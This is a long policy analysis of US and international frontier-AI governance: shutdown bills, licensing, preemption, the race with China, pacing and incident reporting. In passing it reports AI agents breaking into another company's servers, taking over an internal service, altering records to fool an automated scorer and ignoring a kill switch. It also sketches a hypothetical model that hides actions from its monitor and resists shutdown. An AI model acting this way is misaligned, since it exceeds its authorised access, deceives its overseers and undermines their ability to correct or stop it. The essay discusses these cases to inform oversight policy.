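Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. It says the administration now decides what standards powerful models must meet, who may see them early and when the public may have them, although Congress never gave it that job. The think tank leans left, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which is much more sympathetic to the industry, had already described the June order in *What Should Be Done* (2026) as a preapproval regime that was voluntary only in name.

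The administration can point to the order's text and to Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 without a permit. It imposed the export controls three days later, under a different power. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called this the first known American use of export controls in this way.

GPT-5.6 is better evidence for the charge, because a licence is permission that a company must have before it acts, and OpenAI waited for permission before launching the model widely. In theory it could have refused to wait, but it had seen a rival lose its best product two weeks earlier. After these two cases, a company cannot safely assume that it can launch a frontier model without approval, though they don't prove that every such model needs it.

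Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the new arrangement opaque and "almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reported. He blamed officials' earlier dismissal of the risks, which had left the government without the experts it needed. The secrecy also hurts the public, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials stopped the right model or let a worse one through.

### Three proposals

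| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | A listed incident that has already happened |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| When a court can first review the evidence | After a final order | Before any order | After the order |
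| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Apparently covered | Probably not covered |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination and last at most 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why the danger left no time for this. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, which the Secretary would have to hold and decide within 30 days. At the hearing, the government would have to hand over the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order.

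A final order needs a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding on current facts. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, but the judge may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful, which gives officials wide discretion. The order normally stays in force during the case. Defying an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day and, if wilful, up to ten years in prison.

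The provisional order is the weak point, because the text from the U.S. House of Representatives bars courts from reviewing it until a final order exists, except for claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, no judge would examine the evidence for it. The government could have imposed the entire June ban this way. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but 45 days is a long time for a model that its developer may replace within six months. Congress could let a judge review the evidence within a week while the order stayed in force.

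Under Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, the Commerce Department could not stop a model itself but would have to ask the district court in Washington to do so. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that the government would have to establish a foreseeable, imminent risk of a disaster above the minimum size set in California's SB 53. No other federal body could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the department, much like the independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act.

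Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government would be powerless against a model likely to kill only a few people. That is true, but it is also true of the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same minimum. A more distinctive problem is Anthropic's list of causes, which includes biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. A judge could not stop a model for helping people make nerve agents, however many lives were at risk.

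Requiring a judge's approval is easier to defend. American federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, before the other side has replied, so going to court need not be slow. But the department would have to persuade a judge with no technical training, perhaps overnight, to stop a model that its own staff barely understood. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the draft's shutdown power weaker than the FRONTIER Act's. In comments quoted in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, on the blog thezvi, he added that a weaker power might nevertheless make sense to someone who did not trust the executive branch to use it responsibly.

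The draft was also narrower than Anthropic's own proposal from June, four months earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company wanted governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with no mention of imminence. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reported that, after heavy criticism, Anthropic agreed in October to reconsider the risk thresholds and clarify how blocking would work. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, criticised the draft from the other direction, arguing that it could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups.

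The AI Kill Switch Act first requires large developers to keep the technical means of shutting a model down. This requirement is worth having even if no official ever issues an order, because a stop command does not always work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that failed to respond to a kill switch until people intervened by hand.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response once a "covered incident" had occurred. In US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), such incidents include:

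- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitor
- a system's pursuit of a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a company might have to sue to end one that was no longer needed. The 90-day limit in the FRONTIER Act is better because it makes officials justify continuing a ban even if the company does nothing.

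The fine for defying an emergency order is up to $20 million a day, twice the maximum under the FRONTIER Act. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to pay for a while. The FRONTIER Act's threat of prison would probably concern the company's executives more.

None of the three proposals fits the June ban well. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government would have struggled to prove an imminent catastrophe to a judge or to write a convincing final finding, and none of the incidents listed in the AI Kill Switch Act had occurred. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order might have allowed the ban, but Anthropic would normally have had a chance to repair the filter first, which is what ended the ban.

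### When is a danger imminent?

In ordinary speech, an imminent danger is one that is about to happen. Suppose the police identify a group that is using a chatbot to prepare a nerve agent for an attack, probably next week. They could show that the danger is imminent, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary limit an order to particular people or uses instead of shutting the model down for everyone. But the government would hardly need this power, since the police could arrest the group and the company could close the group's accounts.

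An emergency order would matter more if someone published a bypass that let any customer get the same help. Nobody would know who might use it or when, and the developer could argue that no attack was imminent. By the time the government had evidence of a particular plot, the attackers might have all the instructions they needed.

A gradual loss of control fits the test even less well, because it may have no obvious date. A model might hide small actions from its monitor, then help to train a successor that hides them better, while the company's staff leave more of the checking to both models. At every stage the company could truthfully say that nobody was about to die. By the time deaths were imminent, the model might have copies on other computers or be able to interfere with a shutdown.

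The FRONTIER Act may be less strict than the word "imminent" suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of great harm. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the harm is not close. On that reading, the Secretary could stop a model that had begun to deceive its monitors if the deception created a material chance of mass casualties. A developer would reply that Congress must have meant "imminent" to limit this power. It would be better for Congress to settle the question in the bill than to leave it to a court during an emergency.

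The AI Kill Switch Act has nearly the opposite strengths. Concealment or resistance to shutdown is enough for an order even if nobody has been harmed, which suits loss of control. The bill would act much too late against terrorist misuse, because an attack would normally count only after killing ten people or causing $100 million in damage. The bill also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". OpenAI could argue that its agents' break-in at Hugging Face was part of a test, though the government could fairly reply that a test does not extend to another company's servers.

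Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, suggested a more useful trigger while defending the draft. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, on the same blog, quotes him as saying the aim was to let a court block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". An evaluator can test for both without predicting an attack. If Congress added the AI Kill Switch Act's warning signs, such as resistance to shutdown, the power would cover loss of control and terrorist misuse reasonably well.

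### Stopping too much and stopping too late

Stopping a safe model deprives its customers of a useful tool, and some of them may depend on it for safety. A hospital that had built an agent into its records system could not easily do without it overnight. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider this danger when writing the rules, and consider requiring plans to move essential services to a backup or an earlier model. Waiting too long to stop a dangerous model may lead to deaths, or to a system that nobody can shut down. The public will notice a mistaken shutdown within minutes, but a mistaken delay may stay hidden until the disaster, so officials under daily pressure from customers and companies may tend to act too late. After a frightening incident, they can instead face pressure to stop models too readily.

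The amount of proof required should depend partly on how long the order lasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping a model costs society $50 million a day and that the feared disaster would cost $50 billion. A seven-day order costs $350 million, so it is worth issuing if its chance of preventing the disaster exceeds 0.7 per cent. A 90-day order costs $4.5 billion, so the chance must exceed 9 per cent. This supports the FRONTIER Act's basic design, in which officials can act first on limited evidence but need a fuller case to continue. It also supports making the first order shorter than 45 days.

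Officials should do easy tests even when they need to act quickly. In June, the most informative question was whether other models on the market could do what Fable 5 had done once its safeguards were bypassed, and testers could probably have answered it within a day or two. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would not require a technical assessment, and a final order would require one only if the Secretary had already published assessment methods. Publishing the methods in advance would take few resources and would give companies some idea of what might lead to a ban.

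### Internal models and published weights

The FRONTIER Act would cover a model's development, internal use and release. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer their technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so it seems not to cover a model that only the developer's staff use, such as the research model behind most of the July break-in. A company might even argue that a newly released model is exempt because it earned nothing the year before. The Secretary could widen these definitions by rule, but Congress could easily do so first.

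To use any of these powers, the government also has to know what is happening. OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents to the July attack, and during that time even an official with full legal authority could not have intervened. Incident reports and evaluators with continuous access are as important for overseeing internal models as the power to issue an order.

The government can make a developer take down a model's published weights and stop work on new versions, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep running them. The FRONTIER Act extends an order to altered versions of a model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. This would stop a developer from evading an order by renaming the model, but the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It probably doesn't cover someone who downloaded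 the weights before the order and has no dealings with the developer.

An emergency power can protect the public from an open-weight model only before its release, because no later order can undo publication. Even then, a 90-day order only delays the decision. If the Secretary cannot justify renewing it, the developer may publish the model. Emergency orders therefore cannot replace a requirement for approval before release.

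### Using the power for other ends

A president who can stop a company's main product can also threaten to stop it. The Center for American Progress gives hypothetical examples. An administration might approve a model from a company in which the president's family had invested and delay its rival's, or might secretly demand changes to what a chatbot says about politics. It might also give one party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other.

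The administration and Anthropic were already in conflict before the June ban. The Defense Department had tried to label the company a supply-chain risk. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked that designation, and Axios' *AI+ Government* quotes her as rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand a company a saboteur for disagreeing with it. This history does not prove that the ban was a reprisal, and the government soon slowed OpenAI's release too. But Anthropic could reasonably wonder whether it was, and the letter gave too little detail to check.

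Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would get a copy of every order within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders, state what would end them, and respond within 14 days to a request to lift one. Provisional orders need not be published, which is a mistake because they are the easiest to misuse. The Secretary could redact dangerous details and still tell the public that an order existed.

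The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. This would prevent a repeat of June only if the government cited such a risk. Officials could still impose export controls by citing Chinese access to American technology rather than a catastrophe. Congress could close this gap by requiring similar reasons and court review whenever an export control in practice takes a model away from American users.

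Informal pressure is harder to prevent. OpenAI was asked, not ordered, to limit GPT-5.6, and when a company agrees to a request, a court has no order to review. A law could at least make officials record such requests and report them to Congress, so that people outside the administration could see which companies it had asked to wait and why.

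## Acting when other states and countries may not

Opponents of AI rules often argue that a rule in one place only moves development and its dangers elsewhere. This argument assumes that developers can leave or lose their customers to rivals the rule doesn't cover, that those rivals will not slow down, and that today's leading developers are more careful than whoever would replace them, so a less safe developer would take the lead. If all three are true, a strict government loses an industry without protecting anyone.

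### Does a rule only move the danger?

A developer gains nothing by leaving if the rule covers what it sells. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever its offices are, so a developer could escape it only by giving up its European customers. Companies sometimes move for political reasons. In 2024 Elon Musk said he would move SpaceX's headquarters from California to Texas, citing a state law about schools. But California's SB 53 probably costs a large developer well under 1 per cent of its revenue, which is a weak reason to leave the city where most of its researchers live.

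Rules on training and internal use are easier to escape, because a company can train a model in one place and sell it in another. These rules also matter most for loss of control. California has more reason to worry about relocation than the United States does, because a developer that moved to Texas would lose little. A developer that left the country would need many thousands of advanced chips, and the US government controls their export.

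The second premise is mostly true of voluntary restraint. Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, but its rivals do not have to wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google had released four new Gemini models since mid-October. A national law would solve this problem among American companies, but it would not bind Chinese ones.

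The weakest premise is that the leading companies are careful. OpenAI is a leading company, and its agents broke into Hugging Face. A rule that makes a leading company safer without slowing it down much is worth having even if a careless rival is close behind, since either company could lose control of a system. The leader's care matters less for terrorist misuse, because an attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the attack.

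Together, the three premises make a serious case against a long delay that one government imposes alone, but they give little reason to oppose a duty to report incidents, guard a model's weights or block questions about nerve agents.

### Preemption in the United States

Federal law displaces state law when the two conflict or when Congress says it does, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz led an attempt to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety rules to replace them. The House passed the measure, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it from a budget bill (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

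President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. He also threatened to withhold money from states with such laws, including part of a $42.5 billion broadband fund. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

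An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's order against state AI regulations depended on lawsuits and threats. Six months later, the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money, and state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before (Fox 32 Chicago's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*).

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would set federal rules and, in exchange, bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". Federal standards would replace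 those laws, but state attorneys general could enforce the new standards. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, grew out of this draft and would displace the same three laws.

According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws less strict than the bill itself. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

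It can be hard to judge whether a state law is "less strict" than a federal one. Suppose a state gives developers 72 hours to report an incident but counts only incidents that injure someone, while the federal law allows 15 days but includes near misses. Each law is stricter in one respect. If courts compared whole statutes, a developer might not know for years which deadline applied. Congress could avoid this by requiring developers to comply with both laws unless that is impossible.

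### One national rule, or states acting first

Representative Erin Houchin, who backed the June draft, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could make the country fall behind China (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). A better argument is that developers do not train a separate model for each state. Lawfare points out that a state that changes how companies train models may change the product for the whole country, including people who cannot vote there. Fifty disclosure laws could also confuse the public. One critic quoted by Reason thought they might make models "less legible", presumably because companies would describe the same model in many formats.

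Terrorism and loss of control are particularly good candidates for a national rule. Federal agencies have intelligence about terrorist groups and staff who know how weapons work. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which has campaigned against federal preemption of state AI laws, makes an exception for these subjects. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* lists cybersecurity, loss of control, and weapons of mass destruction and explosives as areas with a clear link to national security. But ARI would let Congress displace state laws only after putting a strong federal system into effect.

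That condition matters because states have passed laws and Congress has not. Saxena reported Representative Sam Liccardo's complaint that Congress was repeating its mistake with social media by waiting for proof of harm. States also try different approaches, such as Illinois's yearly audit, which Congress can study. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, argues that many legislatures working at once will think of things that a single regulator would miss. The patchwork is fairly consistent so far, since the three frontier laws share most of their definitions.

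On the evidence so far, a federal minimum that states may exceed is better than a single national rule for disclosure, audits and incident reports, because a developer can send one state an extra report without altering its model. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei taking a similar view, that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". The case for a single rule is stronger when a state wants to approve or delay training, because everyone in the country would have to wait.

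The Clean Air Act already divides authority in roughly this way. States can set stricter limits for factories, but only California can seek permission to set its own standards for new cars. Other states may copy California's standards, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules.

Preemption will be harder to pass without concessions in the next Congress. As LawAI noted, Republicans needed seven Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster when they held the Senate. From January, Democrats will need only four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, though they will need many more to override a veto.

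### The race with China

The strongest case against slowing down is that the American lead is small and losing it would be permanent. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, Freedom Bunker reported. Anthropic's six-week delay therefore equals between about a tenth and a quarter of the lead. If every American developer had to wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next, and Chinese developers did not, two such waits would use up a six-month lead. The first country whose AI can build better AI might then pull away too fast for anyone to catch up, and its government might use the systems to dominate others. Trump made a similar argument in November when he said "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, in *Bessent*).

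This argument assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's, but Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, partly by training their own models on the American models' answers. When American developers slow down, Chinese developers have less to copy, so they may catch up without being able to overtake.

The United States can also protect its lead by slowing China instead of moving faster itself. Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and stronger protection against the theft and copying of models (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators say more controls will only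 push their companies towards self-sufficiency.

American policy on China's access to AI chips has been inconsistent. Lau and colleagues note that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200 chip. In November the department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A government that approves such sales but rejects safety rules because of competition with China asks the public to bear a risk that it could reduce in another way.

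The strongest argument against competitive deregulation is that one country's accidents can hurt others. In a hypothetical example, two countries each have a 2 per cent yearly chance of causing a disaster that would harm both, and dropping safety rules doubles that chance. One country may get ahead by dropping its rules, but if the other follows, neither has an advantage, and the yearly chance of at least one disaster has risen from about 4 per cent to about 8 per cent. This may happen even when each government makes a sensible choice given what the other did.

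Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have modelled mathematically whether two rival sides will race or stop, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and how sure the two sides are that there is a prize to win. With some values both sides stop, and with others both race. In between, both would prefer to stop but fear being cheated, or the leader stops while the follower races to catch up.

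In that last case, the follower stops sprinting when it decides a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, not when it has fewer chips. If this is right, showing China's government convincing evidence about incidents like July's may do more for safety than another export control. In the model, agreement is also hardest to reach when both sides believe the winner will take everything, so leaders who talk this way make the race harder to stop.

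Neither case is enough to decide on a particular rule, so a regulator should ask how many weeks of the lead over China the rule would use up and how much it would reduce the danger. Publishing a safety framework uses up almost none of that lead, while a 90-day wait for every model uses up a lot of it. The wait is much easier to defend if China does the same.

### Chinese open-weight models and terrorists

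Amodei's estimate covers Chinese models in general, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed models. If the best Chinese open-weight models stay that close, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best American model within about a year. These estimates are based on general ability, so the gap could be longer or shorter for a particular skill, such as troubleshooting work with viruses.

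Safeguards on American chatbots delay a well-informed terrorist rather than stop him. A year's delay is still useful because it gives software companies time to repair the flaws that a new model finds, and governments time to extend the screening of DNA orders. Many terrorists will also keep using popular chatbots, as Boko Haram's fighters have, and every dangerous request to a closed model gives its developer a chance to notice.

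After that year, American law can do little about the model itself. Slowing American development in general would delay the date only to the extent that Chinese developers depend on American models. An understanding with China's government about which models its companies should not release openly would do more. It would also benefit China, because its cities are as vulnerable to a nerve agent as any other country's.

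### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments published short, nearly matching texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The two governments established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in or by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still used "AI".

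The news site Arab 48 pointed out that the American text did not settle who would run the channel or which incidents it would be used for. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned agents behaving in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Those categories would cover an escape like July's and some terrorist misuse, but neither government put them in the published agreement.

Trump and Xi also had different aims. Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, while Xi spoke of keeping it under human control (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

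The results of Trump and Xi's November meeting in Shenzhen are known mostly from what officials said afterwards. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and, Frudd reports, of "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but gave no details. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's official news agency reported only that Xi had urged cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

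A spoken promise is easier to deny later than a written one, and other officials cannot tell exactly what it requires of them. The incident channel is more useful despite its vagueness, because it could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agent for a deliberate attack. To work, it needs named officials on both sides and a list of events that they must report. It also matters whom each government sends to talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the United States sent technical experts to talks in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The same article lists open-source models among the subjects still to be addressed.

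Scientists can do some of this work without waiting for their presidents to act. Saxena reported that Liccardo plans a bill to let American laboratories, universities and think tanks develop shared safety tests and verification methods with Chinese counterparts.

### Amodei's plan to pace development

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development, in case that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown was already necessary, because AI had begun to speed up the building of new AI and the break-in at Hugging Face showed what misaligned agents might do (Amodei, 2026). He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions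 of dollars in damage.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models are worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
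2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed versions of the plan within two days, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. Their support has some value because each was inviting a limit on his own company, but it requires little of them until somebody sets that limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into principles for a law. He would rather block models that pass certain capability levels without matching safety improvements than cap computing power, but he proposed no figures for those levels, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de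 frontera*.

The New Indian Express describes four levels in the third step, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. The lowest should be the easiest, since no government wants terrorists to have such weapons. A limit on how fast AI improves itself would be much harder to enforce, because a data centre where AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. The American and Soviet arms agreements of the 1970s, which Amodei uses as his model, limited missiles that satellites could count.

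China's government also has a reason to distrust the plan, which calls for both its cooperation and tighter controls on its chips. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Amodei could reasonably answer that the controls make an American slowdown safe enough to attempt, but that gives Beijing little reason to join.

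Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams reported that Representative Casar responded to the second essay by repeating his call for a ban. If Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months is right, a plan that depends on new laws and a treaty may well come too late. That is presumably why he wants companies to begin on their own.

### The antitrust waiver

Companies that agree to slow down together may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include an agreement to improve products more slowly. Good motives are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*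 that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause in AI development.

Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). OpenAI saw no need for a waiver merely to discuss safety, and had already been discussing it with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks (Business Today, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*). The two positions are compatible because companies can usually share a better test or a warning about a dangerous flaw, while an agreement about when to release a product carries much more legal risk.

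On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one as proof of intent. They do not claim that the safety fears are fake.

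The companies can reply that publicly agreeing that slower progress would be good is not a contract to slow down. Google's four new models that autumn weaken any claim that it had stopped competing. Anthropic's delay is also lawful if the company made that decision alone. But the suit asks for triple damages, so even a weak case may make company lawyers cautious about useful conversations.

Opponents of the waiver mostly share FTC chair Andrew Ferguson's worry about "moat digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* warns of a cartel. Companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their models could easily move on to discussing prices or which customers each will serve. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring that officials attend the meetings, that any agreement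 be published and that the waiver end after a year or two.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors for national defence. Using it would require the support of the president, who has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

A statute that set the pace would need no waiver, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Elected legislators would choose the limit, and it would bind even developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei also considers regulating all the American frontier companies the most effective method. A waiver is worth considering mainly as a temporary measure, for the months or years Congress might take to pass such a law.

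## Checking whether the rule works and correcting it

A few years after adopting a rule, a government will want to know whether it was worth having. Whether a catastrophe has happened will be of little help in judging this. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 per cent without the rule and 0.5 per cent with it. The chance of five years without a disaster is then about 95 per cent without the rule and 97.5 per cent with it, so a regulator would learn almost nothing from them. A disaster-free record would have to last more than 450 years before it was ten times as likely with the rule as without it. Regulators therefore have to learn from smaller events and from tests.

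### Compliance and reduced risk

Officials can measure compliance by counting the frameworks published and the reports filed on time. A rule must be followed to reduce risk, but a developer can comply fully with a weak plan, so officials also need to know whether dangerous events have become rarer or harder to cause.

| Risk | Evidence of compliance | Evidence of reduced risk |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist misuse | The developer tested its safeguards before release | Testers take longer to get past the safeguards, and gain less over a search engine when they do |
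| Loss of control | The developer published its rules for internal use | Agents take fewer unauthorised actions per 1,000 runs, and staff notice them sooner |

Raw incident counts can mislead. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The rise may reflect wider use of AI or better reporting, and the figures mix minor failures with serious ones. A fall could be equally misleading if models had become better at hiding what they do.

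A developer can partly correct for the escapes its monitoring misses by planting simulated ones and counting how many the monitoring catches. If it catches 60 of 100 planted escapes and 30 real ones, the true number of real escapes is probably closer to 50. This works only if the planted escapes are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

### Would the developer have had to report the break-in?

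The enacted text of SB 53, from the California Legislature, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

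The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and did too little damage to count as a catastrophe, so only the deception clause could apply. The exception for tests would probably not help OpenAI, because its test measured hacking and was not designed to make agents deceive the company. But OpenAI could dispute whether altering records to fool an automated scorer counts as deceiving the company, and there is no agreed way to show that catastrophic risk has "materially increased". OpenAI could therefore have defended not filing a report, though a cautious lawyer would have filed one.

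If the duty applied, OpenAI had to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline was 4 August if that period began when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. The report had to include only the date, the reason the incident qualified, whether it involved internal use, and a short description.

The FRONTIER Act, which applies even if no one is injured, would almost certainly have required a report of the break-in within 72 hours. It might also have covered the agents' takeover of an internal OpenAI service, which investigators found about a week before the attack. If the takeover counted as a loss of control, a report would have been due before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, and an official could have asked why testing was resuming. OpenAI might have argued that it still controlled the agents because it could switch them off. Congress could prevent this dispute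 by defining "loss of control".

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a specific purpose and never adapted it to general-purpose models. Under that definition, an incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The break-in might fit only the property category, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so the Act, read literally, probably didn't require a report.

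The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice fill this gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents to be reported. Neither binds a court, but OpenAI has signed the code, which gives signatories five days to report such a breach. The Act also applies only to models on the European market, which may exclude the unreleased research model behind most of the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, was also involved, and that probably brought the whole incident within the Act.

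| Rule | Duty to report the break-in | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Arguable, under the deception clause only | 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act, had it been in force | Almost certain | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, read literally | Probably none | Without undue delay |
| EU code and Commission guidelines | Probable | Five days |

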